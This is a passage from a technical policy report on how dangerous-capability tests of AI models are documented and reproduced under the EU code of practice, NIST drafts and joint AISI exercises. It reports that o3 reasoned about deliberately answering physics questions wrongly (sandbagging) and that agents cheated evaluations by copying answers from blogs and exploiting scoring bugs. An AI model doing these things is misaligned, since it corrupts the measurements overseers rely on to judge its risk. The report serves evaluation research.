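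Measure 7.3 does not list the token budget, temperature, number of attempts or version of the test software, so these settings are less certain to appear. A good description of how the company ran a test would cover them, but the measure does not specify how detailed that description must be. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail where their size or capacity makes this necessary.

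Five samples are enough to show what the model's work looks like but not enough to check a score. Suppose a company made ten attempts on a cyber range, of which three succeeded, and drew five of them at random. The chance of drawing no successful attempt would be

C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 21/252,

or about 8%. For rare behaviour, five samples are much weaker. If one response in a hundred from a large test contained dangerous instructions, five random samples would include such a response only about 5% of the time, and it would take about 300 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

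The code makes up for this in two ways. The company must also include any trajectory (the code's term for a transcript) that materially affects its understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also ask for more random samples afterwards, and the company must supply "a sufficiently large number". With all the transcripts and the scoring rules, the AI Office could recompute the score, though not rerun the test.

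#### Keeping the report current

Under Measure 7.6, signatories update the Model Report if they have reason to think that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One such reason is a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. If a test score was still rising at the token limit, as in AISI's test, a company that later let users run the model for much longer might need to reassess the risk even without changing the model's weights. A better test method, or evidence that a test no longer represents real use, can also trigger an update.

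For its most capable models on the market, a company must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The update requirement fills a gap in NIST's draft on benchmarks. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog, which help a second tester find the record for the right version.

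### Who sees which record

A signatory produces several records, and most of them go only to the AI Office.

| Record | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office, in full | Within 5 business days of the company confirming it |
| Model Report | AI Office, with redactions only if national security law requires them | By the model's release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
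| Detailed description of the evaluations | AI Office | On request; companies keep it for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Key decisions and reasons for choosing particular methods | AI Office | On request |
| Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | Public | No deadline |

A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can release its model with only an interim report. That report must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but can omit the test results and methods listed in Measure 7.3. The AI Office might therefore wait up to three working weeks after release for the evidence behind the company's decision.

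Measure 10.1 commits signatories to keeping a fuller record, with detailed descriptions of their evaluations (including results and strategies) and of the model's architecture and safeguards. They must keep it for at least ten years, which is long for a field in which a model can go out of use within a year or two. But the measure does not specifically mention full transcripts or test code. If a company deleted those and kept a careful written account, a tester in 2035 could read how the test worked but could not recompute the score.

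Signatories also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing a particular method. They don't have to collect these in one place until the AI Office asks. The reasons could be very useful when two results differ, because they might show why one tester rejected a setting that the other used. If a company waits years to compile the reasons, its staff may no longer remember them.

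Signatories have to tell the public much less. Under Measure 10.2, they need to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but signatories can leave out anything whose publication would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A company could therefore comply without publishing any test settings, although some publish more than they have to.

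### The quality standard in Appendix 3

Appendix 3 covers the quality of the tests in a full assessment. Signatories commit to "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test, without errors of method that could undermine it. The glossary's examples of how to show it include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, keeping test questions out of the training data, and rerunning tests under different conditions. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect. If a model can take over a network in 10% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no success about 35% of the time. It takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

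External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Signatories can show it by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. AISI did this when it said its range had no active defenders. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test.

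#### Elicitation

Signatories to the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating the model and to prevent it from deceiving them by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). The code's examples of elicitation methods include changes to computation, scaffolds, tools and prompts, as well as further training.

At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and must test the model as they expect customers to use it, for example with an equivalent scaffold. A second tester can therefore usefully ask which attacker the first tester had in mind. But companies write their own scenarios, so one could assume a lone amateur and another a well-funded criminal group, and their tests would involve very different amounts of work.

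The code is more specific about attackers in its section on protecting models from theft, which describes outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An equally specific description for elicitation would make it easier to compare two companies' results.

#### Staff, time and access

The code of practice requires test teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Suggested qualifications include a PhD, having developed a widely used test method, and three years of relevant work. Companies must also give the team enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a shorter test does not automatically break the code.

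The testing team gets adequate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its raw numerical outputs and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also gets enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that could artificially lower the score. The Model Report describes these resources, so the AI Office can tell whether a low score followed a serious attempt or a rushed one.

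### What "reproducible" means in the code

Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This should let other researchers and engineers validate, reproduce or improve on the results.

The code's wording closely resembles the National Academies' definition, which covers recomputing a result from existing data. But in a test of an AI model, "input data" most naturally means the questions or tasks, so the code's definition also seems to cover running the model again with the original files. On AISI's range, for example, someone could make ten new attempts with AISI's network, scaffold and settings, and check whether the result was consistent with 3 successes in 10.

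The definition does not fully cover reproducibility across testers. A test could count as reproducible under the code even if every other institute got a much lower score with its own set-up. The code also doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as consistent.

Uplift studies fit this definition poorly. Another team can reanalyse the original data, but it can't repeat the study under the same conditions, because the participants have already learned from the first attempt. It would have to recruit new participants, who would differ from the original ones.

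The glossary gives three kinds of evidence that a test is reproducible:

- Successful peer review, or successful reproduction by independent third parties.
- Secure release to the AI Office of adequate amounts of test data and code, with documentation of the method, the test and computing environments, and the elicitation techniques.
- Use of publicly available APIs (interfaces through which outside software can reach a model), technical standards and tools.

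Signatories must make their tests reproducible, but they can choose among these forms of evidence or use something else, and some of the options are weak. With the data, code and environment, the AI Office could run the test again. Peer reviewers often read a paper without rerunning anything. A public API shows only that others can reach the model, usually with its safeguards on, and it stops being useful once the company withdraws the model.

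### Outside testers

Signatories normally need both their own staff and independent external evaluators to test the model. The external evaluators must have the right expertise, protect sensitive information, and not depend on the company financially or otherwise. The company must give them adequate time, resources and information, which can include test sets and past results. They are the outside testers most likely to have what they need to repeat a company's test.

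A company doesn't need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires scores no higher than the reference model's on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify the exception in the Model Report.

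After release, Measure 3.5 gives a further group of independent evaluators free access to the company's most capable models, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". They can use the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, read the model's reasoning. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Measure 3.5 doesn't give evaluators the Model Report or the company's test files, so if they ran a similar test on the same model and got a different score, they might not be able to find out why.

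### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

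These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that have not signed the code. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if this is insufficient, the Commission can test the model under Article 92. The AI Office can obtain both the record and the model, so it is the second tester with the best chance of reproducing a result.

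The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq gives 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests came a few weeks after widely reported security incidents at large AI companies.

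Some of the questions covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. The AI Office has not published the answers, so outsiders can't tell how much detail about test conditions it received.

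The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. It is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' views on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not published a test of its own by early December 2026.

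The AI Office is also working out who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts were broadly positive but raised some concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change. NPR describes a lopsided relationship between AI companies and their outside evaluators, with possible conflicts of interest. Clear rules on independence would therefore make external results easier to trust, but would not by themselves make them easier to reproduce.

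### Guidance and standards that could fill in the code

The code leaves many practical questions to other documents. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, published by the US research organisation RAND in May 2025, two months before the final code, aims at the same three qualities as Appendix 3. It collects practices from fields such as statistics, psychology and biology, and arranges them by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation.

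This arrangement suits test records because testers have to note many settings long before they write the report. RAND makes specific suggestions for benchmarks and uplift studies, and general ones for many kinds of test. The suggestions are preliminary and have no legal force, so a company can sign the code without following them.

*EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting tests of general-purpose models, includes the languages used in testing and, for a model that accepts images and text, whether a result involved both. Beam's developers had to explain whether their virology score involved both. Measure 7.3 has no separate entry for languages or modalities, although signatories must test in the modalities relevant to the risk.

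The European Commission has begun to publish help with interpreting the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Appendix 3 would be more useful to testers.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could eventually matter more than any of these. Under Article 55(2), providers can rely on the code until such a standard is published. A company that follows a harmonised standard is then presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is a stronger legal position than the code offers. There is no public sign of a harmonised standard for testing these models. The drafters say signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover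 the same ground, which could include future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing.

### Criticisms, and what the drafters say

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

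Her criticism is strongest where the public is concerned. Signatories already have to track their key decisions and justify their choice of methods for the AI Office, and the Model Report must explain why the risks are acceptable. But the AI Office has to ask for the record of decisions, and might not know which decisions to ask about. A fixed list of choices, including the reason for stopping a test, would help.

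Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, is more concerned with comparability. He wants requirements clear enough for an evaluator in one country to produce results that a regulator in another can interpret. The Model Report has fixed topics but no fixed format or units, so one company could report its success rate over ten attempts and another its best result from fifty, and both could still cover every topic.

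The chapter's recitals give the reasons for this flexibility: finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", the amount of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and companies should be able to use better methods as they appear. Detailed rules written in July 2025 might well have suited quizzes better than the long cyber tests that AISI was running a year later.

Anka Reuel, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the code, has since told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that systems and groups of agents add many more sources of variation than single models. "It's a mess," she said. Her assessment supports the decision not to prescribe one method, but it also suggests that signatories have committed to a level of rigour they may not yet know how to reach.

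*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) points out that regulators have little guidance on how much evaluation effort they can legally justify requiring. A company can provide another hundred transcripts with little effort, but rebuilding a cyber range so that the AI Office can repeat a test could take weeks of engineering. The code doesn't give the company or the AI Office a way to decide when such a request is disproportionate.

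## How much does a result change when the test conditions change?

Some test conditions change a result far more than others. On cyber tasks, giving the best recent models 20 times as many tokens raised the estimated length of the tasks they can handle from about 2 hours to 14. Rewording the prompt changed the scores of two weaker models by less than six percentage points. For many other conditions, the best figures come from tests of mathematics, software or customer service. Those figures are evidence that a condition can matter, but they don't measure how much it matters for a dangerous capability.

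### Token budget

For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling added roughly the same amount to the success rate *S*:

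*S*(*T*) ≈ *S*(*T*₀) + *b* log₂(*T* / *T*₀)

Here *T*₀ is the smaller budget, *T* is the larger one and *b* is the gain from one doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is 4.3 doublings. If *b* were 5 percentage points, a tester using the higher limit would report a success rate about 22 points above that of a tester using the lower one. An attempt at the higher limit cost only about $10 on average. UK AISI cautions that its samples are too small for precise success rates, and that it can't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model.

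The institute later expressed the effect as a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. UK AISI says the longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate seems to rest partly on extrapolation. The higher limit also makes the measured upward trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.

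A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An institute that tested Mythos Preview with a limit of 10 million would probably have reported no takeovers in ten attempts, rather than three. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models on the institute's two ranges. Their performance rose with the budget without levelling off.

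The effect of the token budget may differ in other subjects. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model has little to check its answers against in a virology quiz, so the budget may matter less there.

Weaker models may also gain nothing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of joint tests of AI agents that government institutes in the International Network ran in July 2025. In the cyber tests, two open-source models, labelled Model E and Model F, attempted capture-the-flag tasks, which require finding a hidden string by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The tasks included 40 professional-level ones from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones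 from the Intercode benchmark.

Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes because the model tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Hitting the limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit was too low, and testers can judge this much better from a curve of success against tokens.

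Testers can draw that curve without running the model again by going through the transcripts of long attempts and counting only the successes that came within each smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends paired comparisons of this kind. In its tests, success on Cybench rose unevenly with the budget, while a larger budget brought no meaningful gain on a benchmark of defensive security work. The method assumes that the model would have acted the same way under the smaller limit, which may be wrong if the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left.

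The result also depends on how a tester divides the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer. These comparisons did not include cyber tasks, but AISI's range probably follows the same pattern. Ten attempts at 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one at 100 million, but so far only the long attempt would have had a chance of taking over the network.

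### Scaffold, tools and prompts

The clearest measurement of the effect of a scaffold, or harness, comes from a reasoning test. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features control which parts of a long history the model can still see.

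ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models. For a dangerous-capability test, the higher figure would usually be more useful, because an attacker can choose whichever scaffold works best.

Seah and colleagues made much smaller changes in their cyber tests. They removed either the scaffold's Python tool or its tools for Bash, a command line. Success rates fell slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. Python and Bash both stayed installed on the machine, so the agents could run one from inside the other. Working around the missing Python tool raised token use on Intercode about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tighter token limit, removing that tool could have lowered the scores much more.

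New prompts did not help either. One included an instruction to reason step by step, and another added a worked example. On Intercode, Model E's average fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either prompt. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with the first and 50.8% with the second. The analysis again found no significant effect, but with two models and wide margins of error, it could have missed a modest one.

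### Temperature

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% of its original value as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that Model F's score held steady because its other settings already excluded the least likely tokens, which Model E's did not. A second tester who copied the temperature but not the other settings could therefore get a different result.

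Seah and colleagues mix up the two models in their closing list of lessons, where they name Model F as the sensitive one. Readers can catch the error only because the same document includes the detailed results.

### Cheating

Testers can count an attempt in which a model cheated as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider these figures robust, and they come from a test suite made up mostly of software tasks. Even so, readers would need to know which rule each tester used to make a sensible comparison between another tester's horizon and METR's.

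NIST explains that cheating is a particular problem in tests of agents, because a model that can write and run code has many more ways to find an unintended solution. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes an AI tool that NIST's CAISI built to search its old transcripts for cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents had found the answers to capture-the-flag tasks in online blogs, and others had exploited bugs in scoring code.

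Copying an answer from a blog and exploiting a bug in the scoring program are both cheating, but they arguably deserve different treatment in a cyber test. Copying is no evidence of hacking ability. Exploiting the bug doesn't solve the task, but it does take some of the skill the test is supposed to measure. If testers record the two separately, readers can decide how to count each.

### Variation between runs

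Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task:

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task *t*. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. A task solved in three of ten runs, as on AISI's range, would contribute 0.16.

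*C* depends on the number of runs. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, *C* will average 0.2 with five runs per task and 0.1 with ten, so testers should compare values only when they come from the same number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the agent's sequence of actions and its costs from run to run, since two attempts can reach the same result through different actions. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, neither of which measures a dangerous capability, and reached the same overall conclusion as Princeton's comment to NIST.

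Results on cyber tasks also vary a great deal between attempts. Seah and colleagues report that Model E had mixed results on 49% of the Intercode tasks, solving them in some of its ten attempts but not in others. Model F had mixed results on 57%. The average over all tasks was much steadier, with a standard deviation between attempts of at most about 5.5 percentage points, because bad luck on one task tends to offset good luck on another.

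The uncertainty in that average barely shrank after about five attempts. Five attempts may therefore be enough for a benchmark that averages over dozens of tasks, but not for AISI's range, which is a single task.

### The grader

The July 2025 exercise also tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Human annotators and two AI judges marked the same transcripts as safe or unsafe. The judges disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The rate ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the language. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans. For example, some judges passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, while the humans failed it for partly complying.

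A disagreement rate of 23% can shift the score by much less than 23 points, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of transcripts and wrongly fails 8%, the pass rate rises by only 7 points. The human marks are also imperfect, since annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an action was harmful. These tests measured safe behaviour rather than capability. But an AI judge that marks written answers about biology could make similar mistakes, and a second tester with a different judge could get a different score from the same answers.

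Automated grading can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that caused testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, so another model's score was 17% too low.

### The provider and the test environment

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, lists cloud hosting, hardware and quantisation among the choices that may affect results. The institutes did not vary these one at a time, so they give no figure for the effect of each. If a second tester gets a lower score from another provider's copy of a model, the tester cannot use the institutes' results to judge whether the provider is a plausible cause.

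Faults in the test environment are easier to find. Seah and colleagues report signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed all ten attempts on one task, where the test machine could not reach a file that anyone could open in a web browser. On another task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong file name.

Faults in the test environment did not necessarily cause every failure in which they appeared, because the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. The institutes searched for faults by keyword, which can miss faults or flag harmless messages. Even so, a tester who repaired the environment could easily get a higher score without improving elicitation.

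### When several institutes test the same model

The most direct evidence on whether different testers get the same results comes from the Network's pilot in October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), neither of which measures a dangerous capability.

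For the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. For the reading test, they wrote different prompts to see how much the score would change.

| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after debugging | Reading score | Approach to the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
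| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | No change | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | No change | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the US score. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the software extracted its final answers. After the correction, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up, an effect ISO calls laboratory bias.

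The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points because the US had put more work into its prompts, not because of a bug. Prompts had a larger effect here than in the later cyber tests, perhaps because the US combined several changes and tuned them for the reading benchmark.

The pilot is encouraging in one way, because three institutes working together found and fixed a hidden error within weeks. But they had an open model, public questions, each other's code and weekly meetings. An outside tester with only a company's published report would not have the kind of shared files the institutes used to find the cause.

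Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, in February 2025. It aimed to find out whether results change with the language of the test, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The participants also examined how well automated graders worked, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). For the July 2025 exercise, the institutes responded to feedback by separating the AI judges' verdicts from the human annotators' sheets, so that the verdicts would not influence the annotators.

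The July 2025 exercise was the Network's largest at the time, according to Seah and colleagues. The nine participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, while the others translated tasks and marked results. The exercise was a good way to compare graders, but despite its size it did not test whether another institute would get the same result from its own runs.

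The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia all ran cyber tests from a common baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to Bash and Python. Each then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues report the main results by model and benchmark rather than by institute, so readers can see the effect of changing a setting but not the effect of changing the tester.

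The choice of benchmark had the largest effect in that analysis. Both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode. Two institutes could therefore report a "capture-the-flag success rate" of 10% and 67% for Model E only because they used different benchmarks.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) studied the three exercises and found that no later one had been published. The pilot therefore remains the Network's clearest published comparison of scores from different testers. It used a model from 2024 and two benchmarks that the institutes considered too easy for that model.

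### What testers can learn from transcripts

Two models can get similar scores for different reasons. On Cybench, Model E solved about 10% of tasks and Model F about 8%. Seah and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, while Model E did so in fewer than 10% and kept going until it ran out of tokens. To elicit better performance from Model F, a tester might try a scaffold that discourages quitting. The same change would probably do little for Model E, whose problem was repetition.

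Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need transcripts to check whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, and whether the agent did anything harmful while producing its result. Several of their examples matter for dangerous capabilities. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Other models refused a task or stopped working without explanation, and the grader counted both as failures.

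The paper's case study uses the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It measures pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five of its attempts, which is much stricter than pass@5. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused testers to underestimate pass^5 by nearly 50%. The effect on an ordinary success rate would normally be smaller, because pass^5 counts all five attempts as a failure if any one of them fails.

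Reading every transcript is rarely practical. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests combining random samples with transcripts chosen deliberately, such as those from tasks with mixed results and attempts that barely passed or failed. The few turns before and after an important moment can be more useful than a whole transcript. NIST warns that spot checks may not be enough to find rare behaviour such as cheating, and recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts. These tools flag some transcripts wrongly and miss others, so testers still need to check a sample of both the flagged and unflagged transcripts.

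Transcripts can also be incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to work out exactly what input an agent received, because its instructions may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, so that a second tester can tell whether a disagreement is about what the model did or how to grade it.

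### Which conditions matter most?

This ranking reflects the size of each effect and the strength of the evidence. The effects are in different units, so the order is approximate. The joint exercises give no figures for the last two conditions, so these are unranked.

| Rank | Condition | Largest measured effect | Evidence for dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token budget | Time horizon rises from about 2 to 14 hours | Good for cyber tasks and recent models |
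| 2 | Treatment of cheating | Time horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours | **No good measurement**: one model, mostly software tasks |
| 3 | Scaffold | Score rises from 62.7% to 99.9% | **No good measurement**: a reasoning test, and only minor changes on cyber tasks |
| 4 | Temperature and related settings | Score falls by about 39% of its original value | Fair: cyber tasks, but only one of two models was sensitive |
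| 5 | Grader and answer extraction | Scores up to 17% too low | **No good measurement**: software, mathematics and safe-behaviour tests |
| 6 | Prompts | 9.4 points on a reading test, under 6 on cyber tasks | Weak: two models and two alternative prompts |
| 7 | Variation between runs | About half of tasks give mixed results | Good for cyber tasks, and more attempts reduce the uncertainty |
| 8 | Faults in the environment | Signs of faults in 13–40% of failed attempts | **No good measurement** of the effect on the score |
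| – | Provider and quantisation | No figure | **No good measurement** from the joint exercises |
| – | Safeguards on or off | No figure | **No good measurement** from the joint exercises |

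## Could two testers follow the same guidance and still get different results?

Yes, two testers can give the same model the same tasks, document their tests according to the guidance, and report success rates of 30% and 83%. The gap comes from the number of attempts, which most of the guidance covers only with a general phrase. A fuller record would let a reader explain the gap, but to prevent it, the testers would have to agree on a protocol before they started.

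### Two testers, twenty tasks

In an invented example, Ada and Ben both test how well a model can break into computer systems. They use the same 20 tasks, model version and scaffold. In each task, the model has to find a hidden string, and a program checks the answer. The model has a 30% chance of solving any task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent.

Ada has a small budget, so she gives the model one attempt at each task. On average it will solve 6 of the 20, a score of 30%. Ben gives the model five attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. His expected score is

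1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

or 83%, which is between 16 and 17 tasks.

Ada and Ben can both find support in NIST's misuse-risk guidance. NIST suggests that developers consider cheaper tests first and move on to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk, so Ada could defend her single attempt, at least as a first step. NIST also tells developers to maximize the model's performance, which Ben could say he was doing.

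Reporting margins of error would make the confusion worse. If the model solves 6 tasks for Ada and 17 for Ben, the 95% confidence intervals are about 15–52% and 64–95%. Because these don't overlap, a reader who didn't know about the attempts would probably conclude that one tester had made a mistake or that the two had tested different models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that how testers combine attempts affects what they measure. A third tester could take Ben's 100 attempts and count a task as solved only if at least three of its five attempts succeeded, a version of the "majority-of-N" rule the Network mentions. That tester's expected score would be about 16%, while a plain average of the same attempts would again give about 30%.

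The choice could change a decision about safeguards. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of the tasks. Ada's result falls below that threshold and Ben's is well above it. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must define measurable capability thresholds, but "half of the tasks" isn't fully measurable until the company says how many attempts the model gets.

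#### Why the number of attempts isn't enough

If Ada's record says "one attempt" and Ben's says "best of five", a reader can see why the scores might differ. But the reader still can't convert one score into the other, because the conversion depends on how the model's successes are spread over the tasks. All three models below average 30% on a single attempt:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Expected score, one attempt | Expected score, best of five |
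|---|---|---|
| 30% on all 20 tasks | 30% | 83% |
| 60% on 10 tasks, 0% on the other 10 | 30% | 49% |
| 100% on 6 tasks, 0% on the other 14 | 30% | 30% |

More attempts greatly improve the first model's results but don't improve the third's at all. The reader needs the result of every attempt at every task to tell the models apart, so Ada's single attempts would not be enough.

Ben's stopping rule also matters. To save money, he might move on to the next task as soon as the model succeeds. With the second model in the table, he would then get about 10 successes in about 66 attempts. A reader who divided successes by attempts would get 15%, half the true average, because the impossible tasks take up most of the attempts. If Ben had recorded the order of his attempts, the reader could avoid this mistake by using only the first attempt at each task.

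### Fifteen items, four sets of guidance

The table below compares the guidance on fifteen things a second tester would want to know.

- *Named* means that the guidance lists the item, or an obvious equivalent, among the things to record or report.
- *General* means that only a broader phrase covers it, such as NIST's "in enough detail to reproduce it".
- *Absent* means that no such phrase covers it either.

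Advice on how to run a test counts as *named* only if testers also have to write down what they did. The marks show how specific the guidance is, not how binding it is.

The NIST AI 800-1 column covers the documentation list for capability tests. The NIST AI 800-2 column is based on published descriptions of the draft. An *N* marks an entry from the Network's guidance, which builds on the draft, so NIST's own wording may be less specific. The ISO/IEC column is based on clause 5.6 of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which covers test documentation and uses the document types in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3. An asterisk marks an entry based on a summary of 29119-3 rather than its text.

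| Item | NIST AI 800-1 | NIST AI 800-2 | ISO/IEC | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | General, 4.1(b) | Named, N C.3 | General*, test plan | Named, 7.1(3) |
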